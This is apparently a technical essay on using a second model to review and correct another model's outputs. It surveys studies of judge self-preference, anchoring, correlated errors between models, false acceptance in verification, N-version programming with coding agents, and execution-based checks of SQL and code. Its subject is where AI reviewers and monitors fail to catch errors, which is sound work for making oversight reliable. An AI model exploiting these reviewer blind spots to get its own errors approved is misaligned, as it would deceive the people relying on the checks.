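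According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), weak-to-strong generalization requires a reasonably accurate weak model whose confidence matches its accuracy, and a student that trains too long on that model's labels starts to fit its mistakes.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly which mistakes pass to the student in a simplified case, where the student is a linear model and error means squared error. They split the labeller's error into a part e₁ that the student can represent and a part e₂ that it cannot. With A for the error that the student would make even with perfect labels, the basic case gives

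labeller's error = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖²

student's error = A + ‖e₁‖²

The student has a lower error than its labeller when ‖e₂‖², the size of the part of the labeller's error that the student cannot represent, is larger than A. Suppose A is 2 and the labeller's error of 5 consists of one part of size 4 and another of size 1. If the student can represent only the smaller part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can represent only the larger part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher than the labeller's.

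This gives little reason to expect a corrector to avoid learning systematic errors. A student model can easily learn an error such as always subtracting the dates, because it follows a simple rule that scattered errors lack. Correctors are also usually small models that learn from larger ones, whereas Burns and colleagues tested larger models learning from smaller ones.

A team cannot tell from unlabelled data whether a particular corrector has become more accurate than its labeller. Li and Cai construct two situations that look identical without correct labels, but the student does better than its labeller in one and worse in the other. The team therefore needs some corrections that it has checked independently. It can also stop training when accuracy on these corrections begins to fall, even if the training loss is still improving.

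### A preference for familiar text

A reviewer may accept a wrong answer because it resembles what the reviewer would have written. According to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026), Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models' ability to recognise their own news summaries correlated with their preference for them. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) suggested that this preference arises because judges favour text to which they assign a high probability.

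A good model might also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using questions with known answers and looking at cases where exactly one of two answers was right. When the largest Qwen2.5 model chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it in 86% of cases.

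Roytburg and colleagues argue that even the 86% may not be self-preference, since a model that gets a question wrong is likely to misjudge anyone's answer to it. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, replaced the judge's answer with a third model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and asked the judge again. They count only the difference between the two results as self-preference. When they repeated four earlier studies, this control removed 89.6% of the measured effect on average. On the news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries.

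The part that the control removes is still a problem for a correction pipeline, because the judge approves wrong answers to questions it can't answer itself, whoever wrote them. Switching to a judge from another model family with similar ability won't help much, though a more capable one might.

Judges do appear to have some preference for text from related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families compare answers to 194 prompts. To hold quality fixed, they looked at one family's answers at a time and compared how much support different judges gave them. Judges from the same family gave 6.7 percentage points more support than the others. Their own family's text was also about twice as predictable to them per token, and controlling for predictability cut the family effect by 61%. This fits Wataoka and colleagues' suggestion,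 although it is only a correlation. The order of the answers mattered far more, since swapping them changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons.

Precise criteria do not remove a model's preference for its own output. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models predict whether programs would pass individual tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. That ratio is probably inflated because GPT-5 probably fails harder tests than weaker models do. Most of the other judges had ratios between 1 and 2. On a separate instruction-following benchmark, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the preference but did not eliminate it.

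Hiding which model wrote a text is an easy precaution against self-preference, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten judges gave higher scores to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as another model's. Without labels, self-preference in the average scores vanished when the analysis excluded two judges that were poor at telling good text from bad. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in medical evaluation that did not depend on names. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the preference.

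The generator and corrector can also share more general preferences. Three of the four judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) favoured longer answers. If training rewarded the generator for length, a corrector that also favours length will leave its answers long, and using a corrector from another model family may not help when most families share this preference. A shared preference for a confident tone could have a similar effect. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for biases including a preference for specific figures and complex terminology, which can make a wrong answer sound authoritative.

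One remedy is to have another model reword the output before review. In Li and colleagues' tests, rewriting the students' answers to remove their style lowered the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting lowered it to 9.8%. But in the test with human labels, paraphrasing raised GPT-4's bias slightly, from 17.8 to 18.7 points, while adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the bias to 7.3 points.

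Having the judge reason before giving its verdict produced less consistent results. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning first reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues, using their stricter control, found that it sometimes increased harmful self-preference.

Rewording also does not fix substantive errors. A reworded version of the booking code still returns 4, and a corrector that learned the same idiom in pretraining will still approve it.

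### Reading the generator's answer first

A language model's output depends on everything in its prompt, so including an answer in the prompt can bias the corrector towards that answer. Psychologists call the same effect in people anchoring. Reitich's experiment, in which Llama 3.2 became much less accurate after reading solutions from Mistral, may be a strong example.

Such a solution contains arguments as well as an answer, so it might reasonably sway a model. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) avoids this problem by showing judges earlier scores chosen at random, which carry no information about the answer they are judging. These scores still influenced the judges. A team that runs two reviews should therefore keep the first verdict out of the second reviewer's prompt.

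It is unclear whether more reasoning reduces anchoring. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that it was the most effective of several remedies, though none eliminated anchoring. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), more reasoning made no difference. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring slightly on all five test questions, but five questions are too few to establish that the instruction works.

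A more direct remedy is to hide the generator's answer from the corrector at first. The corrector receives only the request and works out its own answer, which the system saves. The system then compares the two answers, with a program if they are short enough, and sends only the disagreements for review. This requires the corrector to generate a full second answer for every request.

When the answers differ, the corrector is a poor choice to decide between them, because it would be comparing its own answer with another model's. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference is much stronger in such comparisons than when a judge checks one answer against a list of criteria. A third model or a person could decide instead.

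Residual correctors need the draft as input, so they can't avoid anchoring by working without it. Anchoring can also enter their training data, since whoever writes a correction has usually read the draft first. A team can check for this by having labellers answer some requests without seeing the draft and comparing those answers with the corrections.

Hiding the generator's answer from the corrector also does not remove any bias from pretraining or training labels. If both models learned to subtract the dates, each will return 4 without seeing the other's work, so their agreement is weak evidence that 4 is right.

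## Measuring how many errors the generator and corrector share

When both models share an error, the corrector approves it and it reaches the user. The rate of these undetected errors is the generator's error rate times the false-acceptance rate, which is the probability that the corrector approves a wrong output. If the generator is wrong 10% of the time and the corrector approves 20% of wrong outputs, 2% of all outputs are undetected errors. If the corrector approves 71% of wrong outputs, the figure is 7.1%, and the corrector catches less than a third of the errors.

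The false-acceptance rate has to be measured on the generator's real errors. Estimating it from the corrector's own error rate assumes that the two models' errors are independent, which is rarely true, even for unrelated models. Under that assumption, two models that are each wrong 10% of the time would both be wrong only 1% of the time.

### Hard inputs cause joint failures

Some inputs are harder than others, and this alone makes separate systems fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program to the same specification and a majority vote decides the output. N-version programming came from hardware design, where spare parts work well because each part wears out independently.

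Let θ(x) be the probability that a program fails on input x, if we pick the program at random from all those that programmers might write. This is the difficulty of the input. The probability that one program fails on a random input is the average difficulty, E[θ]. For any given input, two separately written programs fail independently, so the probability that both fail is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

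P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate under independence, and the variance of the difficulty is the excess over that rate. The excess is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose two models each fail with probability 0.01 on 90% of inputs and with probability 0.5 on the other 10%. Each model fails 5.9% of the time overall, so independence would give a joint failure rate of 0.059², or 0.35%. The true rate is

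0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.025

or 2.5%, about seven times as high. Nearly all of these joint failures happen on the hard inputs. When the generator is wrong, the second model is also wrong about 43% of the time, even though its overall error rate is only 5.9%.

Adding a third model and taking a majority vote only reduces the overall failure rate here from 5.9% to 5.0%. If the models' errors were independent, it would fall to 1.0%. On the hard inputs, each model is wrong half the time, so the majority is also wrong half the time, however many models vote.

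Voting works better when no input is very hard. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, at most 10% of programs fail on any given input. Voting among five programs then cuts the failure rate about 100-fold, but it would cut the rate more than 100,000-fold if the programs failed independently.

The formula assumes that both models find the same inputs hard. If their difficulties differ, the covariance between them replaces the variance:

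P(both fail) = E[θ_G] × E[θ_C] + Cov(θ_G, θ_C)

In the example, if the 10% of inputs that are hard for the corrector were entirely different from the 10% that are hard for the generator, both models would fail on 0.11% of inputs, which is less than if their errors were independent. A corrector whose weaknesses differ from the generator's can therefore be more useful than one with a slightly lower error rate.

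Difficulty may also explain part of the overlap in Song's experiment, where Claude and GPT-5.4 missed many of the same planted errors.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in debugging, which makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike. Language models could likewise become more alike in their errors if the easy errors disappear first and the hard ones remain.

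### Agreement on wrong answers

More accurate models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) studied over 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair, it took the questions both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option.

On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would give one third. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

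Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm after adjustment for accuracy and other known features. Sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face.

On Helm, how often two models made the same error depended more on their accuracy than on whether they came from the same company. According to the regression, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%.

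Models from different companies can also share errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

These figures help estimate how well a system catches errors by comparing two models' answers and flagging every disagreement. Such a system misses an error only when both models give the same wrong answer. In the example above, both fail on 2.5% of inputs. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the system misses errors on 1.5% of inputs.

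Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low.

### A similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy

Agreement on wrong answers does not measure how often two models are wrong together. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* proposes chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), a measure that covers all the questions.

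The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models choose the same option. For one question, this is the product of the two models' probabilities for each option, summed over all the options. c_obs is the average of these sums over all questions.

The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If every question has n options, and p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, it is

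c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

The second term assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. The similarity is then

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A CAPA score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, a negative score means that they agree less often, and the maximum is 1. For example, two independent models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would agree 65.3% of the time. If two models with the same accuracy agree 80% of the time, their CAPA is 0.42.

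CAPA avoids three problems with simpler measures. Plain agreement is high for any two accurate models, since two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right on 81% of questions. Error consistency, an older measure, corrects for accuracy but counts two different wrong answers as agreement. It also leaves out the models' confidence, so it gives the same score whether a model is 51% or 99% sure of an option.

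CAPA can also give a very different result from Kim and colleagues' measure. Suppose two models each miss 20 of 100 four-option questions but share only one missed question. If they choose the same wrong option on it, their agreement on shared errors is 100%, but their CAPA is about −0.1. CAPA better reflects that these two models would be good at catching each other's mistakes.

Similarity also affects how models judge each other. In the same paper, nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For instance, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%,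 against 41% for the smaller Qwen). Models' mistakes also became more alike as their capabilities increased.

### What counts as independent

Both results depend on what we would expect from independent models. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from the two leaderboards with a standard method from educational testing, which assigns each model an ability and each question a difficulty. They applied it to each answer option separately, so a wrong option that most models choose also counts as difficulty.

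Accounting for question difficulty considerably reduced the excess agreement between models, and for some pairs the excess went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Much of the apparent similarity between models may therefore come from how difficult the questions are.

But the method can hide real similarity. It has to infer difficulty from which questions the models get wrong, so a mistake common to all of them looks like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement. As they added models from other companies, the OpenAI models began to look correlated. They could not tell whether the models on Helm are independent given the difficulty of the questions, or so alike that the data cannot be used to detect their similarity. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible definition of difficulty can explain away any amount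 of agreement.

A team can estimate its undetected errors without knowing whether they come from a habit the two models share or from questions that are hard for all models, because the errors get through either way. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since switching model families won't help with questions that are hard for all of them.

### From shared answers to false acceptance

A model that gets a problem wrong may still recognise the mistake in another model's answer, and it may approve an answer it would not have given. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) directly tested how models review answers, using 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters and nine sets of problems. The models judged their own answers, answers from models in the same family and answers from other families.

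Their main measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the generator's accuracy. Suppose the generator is right 90% of the time and the reviewer accepts 95% of right answers. If the reviewer also accepts 20% of wrong ones, then 97.7% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 7.7 points. If it accepts 71% of wrong ones, the gain is only 2.3 points.

Verifier gain was largest when the verifier came from a different model family from the generator and smallest when a model verified its own answers. The gain was smaller when the two models' answers were more similar. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

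Newer models gained little from reviewing their own answers, probably because they already check their work as they answer. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers, compared with 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Verifier gain is meant to predict the result of drawing new answers until the reviewer accepts one, and its predictions were accurate in tests on 144 pairs of models. But redrawing can't remove a systematic error. When the generator has one, the search ends only when the system stops without an accepted answer or the reviewer accepts a wrong one.

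### False acceptance on medical images

The 71% in the opening calculation comes from *Verification Mirage* by Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026). They tested six small open vision-language models on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions, then judged its own answers in a fresh session without seeing the correct answers.

On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Overall, 48.5% of their verdicts were wrong, which is hardly better than chance. False acceptance was more common than false rejection in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and question set.

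A reviewer that approves almost everything would produce a similar result, so Jin and colleagues also tested whether models were more likely to approve their own errors than other models' errors. All six models judged the same 20,394 wrong answers, with no indication of which model had written each one. The analysis adjusted for differences in how lenient each reviewer was and how convincing each model's errors were.

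Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models, with odds ratios between 2.32 and 8.53. If a reviewer accepted 60% of other models' wrong answers (odds of 1.5 to 1), it would accept 78% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32 and 93% at 8.53.

Part of this leniency is a general preference for their own answers, since the models also favoured their own right answers. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the preference was on average 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers. Gemma 4 accounted for more than half of that average, and two of the six models had a stronger preference for their right answers. The evidence that models are more lenient towards their own errors is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this leniency applies only to errors.

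When the models answered the question again without seeing the answer they had to judge, their new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. In a stricter marking of 1,503 wrong answers, only about 8% of the new answers were right. Answering again without seeing the first answer avoids anchoring, but the model still has the same difficulty reading the image.

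False acceptances also persisted when the models used their own verdicts as feedback. Jin and colleagues ran five rounds in which a model answered, reviewed its answer and tried again using the verdict and explanation. Depending on the question set, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers ended up both wrong and approved, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up right. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 41.2% to 38.6%.

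These rates probably overstate the problem for other tasks. In the five models compared, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on everyday ones. All six models in the main study are also small, and each reviewed its own output, which probably leads to more shared errors than review by a different model.

### A check aimed at the disagreement

Jin and colleagues' fix, MirageCheck, replaces the general question "is this answer right?" with a narrow one about the image. It applies only to answers the reviewer has accepted, and it uses the same model in a fresh session for each step.

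The model first answers the question again, without seeing the original answer, to produce a rival answer. Suppose the original answer places a shadow in the left lung and the rival places it in the right lung. The check then has three stages.

- **Contrast.** The model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would separate them, such as which side the shadow is on.
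- **Measure.** A new session sees the image and that question but neither answer, and records what the image shows.
- **Bind.** Another session sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, and chooses the answer that the observation supports.

The approval stands only if the last stage chooses the original answer. The rival doesn't count as a vote against the original, because it only helps define the question.

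The strongest alternative in the study had the model describe the image before judging the answer. The paper's abstract reports that MirageCheck's false acceptance rate was 14.6 percentage points lower than this method's, but averages elsewhere in the paper show a difference of 19.4 points (39.5% versus 58.9%).

Some of that drop comes from rejecting more answers overall, including right ones. On one question set, MirageCheck lowered false acceptance from 72.5% with ordinary review to 40.3%, but raised false rejection from 14.8% to 31.4%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, rose from 56.4% to 64.2%. Rejecting the same number of answers at random lowered balanced accuracy to 55.3%, so MirageCheck does more than make the reviewer stricter.

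Averaged over all the models and question sets, the check's balanced accuracy was only 61.2%, compared with 57.8% for the strongest alternative and 50% for guessing. It also took about nine model calls per answer. In the five-round test, the check kept accuracy at 41.3%, almost exactly its starting level, because it stopped the feedback from doing harm but corrected few answers on balance.

In a related experiment, Jin and colleagues asked models to check claims about whether a marked region lay left or right of an image's centre, or above or below it. The models gave a correct verdict in 48.3% of attempts with no extra information, 57.3% when given the coordinate that settled the question, and 44.3% when given the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant. Even with the coordinate they needed, the models failed to give a correct verdict in 42.7% of attempts.

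### Several programs written to one specification

A second system can be useful even when many of its errors overlap with the first's. The clearest evidence comes from N-version programming. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

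The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for only one of the two possible angles, 180 degrees or zero, when both checks were needed. Knight and Leveson stressed that N-version programming could still be useful, though it was less reliable than the theory had predicted.

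Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, which gave 69 combinations. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million further tests.

The programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many pairs failed on exactly the same tests, even when different agents had written them in different languages. The main cause was a geometry mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, so these programs gave the wrong answer.

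Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote within each. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The share that never failed rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups.

One very bad program accounts for much of this gain. It failed 10,469 times, more than all the others together, and without it the average program would have failed about 173 times. Voting is good at removing such an outlier, but it did nothing when two or three programs in a group shared the geometry mistake. The worst groups still failed 419 times. If the failures had been independent, the average group of three would have failed less than once in a million tests.

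*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages for 224 contest problems, using three prompt styles. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then had groups of three or five programs vote on the remaining tests. The probability of passing every test rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five.

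They compared this gain with the gain that independent failures would have brought. The table gives the fraction that voting achieved.

| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
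| Different prompt styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models made the most difference, and changing the prompt made very little. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, achieved 69% of the possible gain with five programs, but one pair of weak models made the result worse.

Programs that failed in different ways sometimes had the same fault. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall figures such as the size of a grid and ignored how its values were arranged. A team that looks only at which tests fail could therefore overestimate how much its models differ.

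No combination did better than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98, while the strongest pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. It therefore makes sense to try the strongest model alone before building a group. The models in this study were not the strongest of their time, and Nogueira and colleagues chose problems of medium difficulty. Their baseline also treats all tests of a problem as equally hard, so some of the shortfall probably comes from hard tests, as Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts.

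Both experiments used voting, which needs a majority of right answers. A single reviewer can reject a wrong program, but it can also approve one even when it would have written a correct program itself. The overlap between the errors in two models' programs is therefore only a rough guide to how many errors one model will catch when reviewing the other's programs.

### Measuring the overlap for a particular pair

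A team can measure false acceptance for its own generator and a candidate corrector with a few hundred labelled outputs. The team first labels a random sample of the generator's real outputs as right or wrong, as it would to measure the repair and damage rates. Errors that an earlier reviewer caught are a poor substitute because they exclude the ones the reviewer missed.

For each error, the candidate then does two tasks in separate sessions. In one, it answers the original request without seeing the generator's output. In the other, it reviews that output with the same prompt and information it would have in use. Suppose the results for 100 errors are as follows.

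| Candidate's own answer | Errors | Approved in review |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer as the generator | 40 | 34 |
| A different wrong answer | 15 | 6 |
| Right answer | 45 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 45 |

The corrector accepts 45% of the generator's errors (the false-acceptance rate), so a generator that is wrong 10% of the time would have undetected errors in 4.5% of its outputs. Because the sample contains only 100 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the false-acceptance rate is about 36% to 55%, which puts undetected errors between 3.6% and 5.5% of outputs.

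A new prompt is unlikely to help much with the errors in the first row, because the candidate shares them. In the last row, the candidate can solve the problem but approved a wrong answer anyway, perhaps because of anchoring or a careless review. Comparing the two models' answers would catch those five errors but miss all 40 in the first row, including six that the review caught. Accepting an output only when the answers match and the reviewer approves would let 34 errors through, but it would also flag more correct outputs.

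The next step is to compare how readily the candidate accepts its own errors and those of a third model. Its own errors are already available from the session in which it answered the requests. The candidate reviews both sets in fresh sessions without being told which model wrote each error. Where possible, both sets should come from the same requests, so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for favouritism.

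If the candidate accepts 70% of its own errors, 45% of the generator's and 42% of the third model's, it accepts the generator's errors about as often as an unrelated model's. If it instead accepts 68% of the generator's errors, that is almost as often as it accepts its own, and a candidate from another family is worth testing. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that this higher rate is more likely when the candidate and generator belong to the same family.

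The team should break these counts down by type of error, as with the repair rate, because a candidate with a low overall rate could still approve every booking error.

A team that plans to use two reviewers should test both on the same errors and count how many both approve. If each approves 45% of the errors, multiplying the rates gives about 20% approved by both, but the true share could be as high as 45% if they approve the same ones.

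## Validating corrections by running them

Running an output can expose an error that the generator and the corrector share, because the result doesn't depend on either model's judgment. The booking code fails a test that expects 5 days, no matter how many models approve it.

Software engineers call the expected result of a test the test oracle. It is independent of the models only if it comes from another source, such as the client, because a model that writes its own tests may repeat its mistake in them.

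The chance of missing an error then depends on which inputs the team tries. If a program is wrong on a share f of inputs, n randomly chosen tests all miss the error with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ

When f is 1%, eight tests miss the error 92% of the time and 300 tests miss it 5% of the time. The booking error is much easier to catch. The code is wrong for nearly every booking this client takes, so one test with the right kind of input exposes it.

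### What each signal can refute

The table lists the signals that a team can get without asking a model, roughly in order of how much they can refute.

| Signal | What it can refute | A systematic error it catches | A systematic error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing and compiling | That the text is a valid program | Using functions from another database's version of SQL | Subtracting the dates |
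| Runtime errors | That the program finishes on this input | Asking for a column that the database doesn't have | Joining the wrong table, if the query still returns rows |
| Tests with known answers | That the tested inputs give the right results | Subtracting the dates, if a test expects 5 | Charging for cancelled bookings, if no test includes one |
| Comparison with a reference program | That the two programs agree on the inputs tried | Mishandling leap years, if the client's old program gets them right | Subtracting the dates, if the old program does so too |
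| Comparison of database results | That a query returns the same rows as a reference query | Listing a customer once per order | The same error, if no customer in the database has two orders |

Signals further down the table require the team to supply more. A parser needs only the text, but checking against known answers requires someone to provide them. With a reference program, the team doesn't have to write answers by hand and can compare results on thousands of past bookings. Comparing database results works the same way, but benchmarks usually run both queries on a single database, which makes the check weaker than it sounds.

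For text-to-SQL systems, which turn questions into database queries, *TAHOE* (2026) separates syntax errors, which the database engine rejects by itself, from semantic errors, which only a known answer or a person can reveal. In one of its examples, the user wanted ties included, but the query ended in LIMIT 1, which returns a single row. The query is valid, so it runs without an error.

### What error messages reveal about a query

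*LitE-SQL* (Piao, Lee and Park, 2025) measures which errors a small model can fix from the database's error messages, sorting failures into syntax errors, missing columns, missing tables and everything else. If a query fails, the model receives the question, the failed query and the error message, and tries again.

Missing columns were the most common error before correction. Correction reduced errors in all four categories for all three model sizes. The 7B model fixed all of its syntax errors on BIRD, and the larger models fixed almost all of their missing-table errors. A "no such column" message shows that the column doesn't exist, so it exposes the mistake even if every model involved makes it.

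Accuracy improved much less. Adding the training on execution feedback raised the 7B model's accuracy from 58.2% to 60.6% on BIRD and from 83.6% to 84.4% on Spider, an easier benchmark. Most of the remaining wrong queries probably ran without an error. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fix a query that joins the wrong table and still returns results. Their training doesn't address such queries either, because it teaches the model to prefer any query that runs, right or wrong, over one that fails.

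A stronger model doesn't remove this limit. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models*, Estévez, Espejo-Moreira and colleagues (2026) gave a query one round of correction only if it failed or ran for more than two minutes, so a query that ran and returned the wrong rows was never corrected. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote queries directly, correction raised the share of simple questions that returned exactly the right rows from 84% to 94%. With a more elaborate step-by-step method, the share after correction was 97% for simple questions, 44% for medium ones and 59% for hard ones. The medium and hard groups had only ten questions each, so their figures are rough.

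Error messages also vary in how much they help. *SafeQL* (2026) points out that some give a model no hint of how to fix the error. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) therefore uses separate repair instructions for runtime errors, timeouts and empty results.

### Comparing results on one database

Benchmarks such as BIRD count a query as right if it returns the same rows as a reference query written by a person. Execution accuracy is the share of questions that pass. But two different queries can return the same rows by chance. In *The Stochastic Shift* (2026), a query left out DISTINCT, the keyword that removes duplicates, and still passed because the test database contained no duplicates.

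One remedy is to search for a database on which the two queries return different results. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver to look for a small one. For example, if one query selects ids above 1 and the other selects ids above 2, their results differ on a table whose only id is 2. This stricter check lowered the measured accuracy of ten text-to-SQL methods on BIRD by 11.3% to 14.2%.

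The search also found many faulty reference queries. One question asked for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The generated query and the reference both returned 28 August 1989, but the reference was wrong because it excluded only one of the two test results it should have. For another question, one query counted patients and the other counted examinations, and both returned 2. The question was ambiguous, so either query could be right.

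In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of check with the judgment of two SQL experts. The stricter check ran each query on several databases instead of one. For two models, the experts judged 17.7% and 15.1% of the answers that passed this check to be wrong, and only 36.8% and 36.3% of those that failed it. Each kind of check agreed with the experts on 74% to 80% of answers. Liu, Qiao and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the 508 questions had a defective reference query.

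A mismatch with a reference query is a reason to look at both queries. A team that builds its own tests should have someone check the reference queries before using them to accept or reject corrections.

### Accepting or rejecting a correction

The team runs the original and the correction on the same inputs and logs every input on which their outputs differ. It accepts the correction only if at least one test that the original failed now passes and no test that the original passed now fails.

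Suppose the original booking program subtracts the dates, returns 0 for cancelled bookings and gives an error for impossible dates. Correction A adds one to every result. Correction B adds one unless the booking is cancelled. The client has supplied eight expected results.

| Test | Expected | Original | Correction A | Correction B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 March 2027 | 5 | 4 (fail) | 5 | 5 |
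| 10 March 2027 only | 1 | 0 (fail) | 1 | 1 |
| 28 February to 1 March 2027 | 2 | 1 (fail) | 2 | 2 |
| 28 February to 1 March 2028 (leap year) | 3 | 2 (fail) | 3 | 3 |
| 30 December 2027 to 2 January 2028 | 4 | 3 (fail) | 4 | 4 |
| Cancelled booking | 0 | 0 | 1 (fail) | 0 |
| Last day before first day | error | error | error | error |
| No last day | error | error | error | error |

The original passes three of the eight tests, Correction A passes seven and Correction B passes all eight. Correction A fails a test that the original passed, because it would charge for a day on every cancelled booking. Under the rule, the team rejects Correction A and accepts Correction B. If Correction A were the only one available, rejecting it would leave the team with the original, which is wrong for most bookings, so the team should send the newly failing test back to the corrector and ask for another attempt.

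The rule sometimes rejects a good correction because two faults in the original cancel out. Suppose the original also ignores days when the site is closed. For a booking from 1 to 5 March with one closed day, it returns 4, which happens to be right. Correction B returns 5 and fails. This would appear in the log, and the next correction could fix both faults.

Inputs without known answers are useful too. The team could run both programs on a thousand past bookings and read the log. Correction B should change every active booking by exactly one day and leave cancelled bookings unchanged, so a booking that changed by two days would need to be investigated.

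The procedure prevents damage only on the inputs that the team tests, so it lowers the damage rate without bringing it to zero.

### When the reviewer rejects correct code

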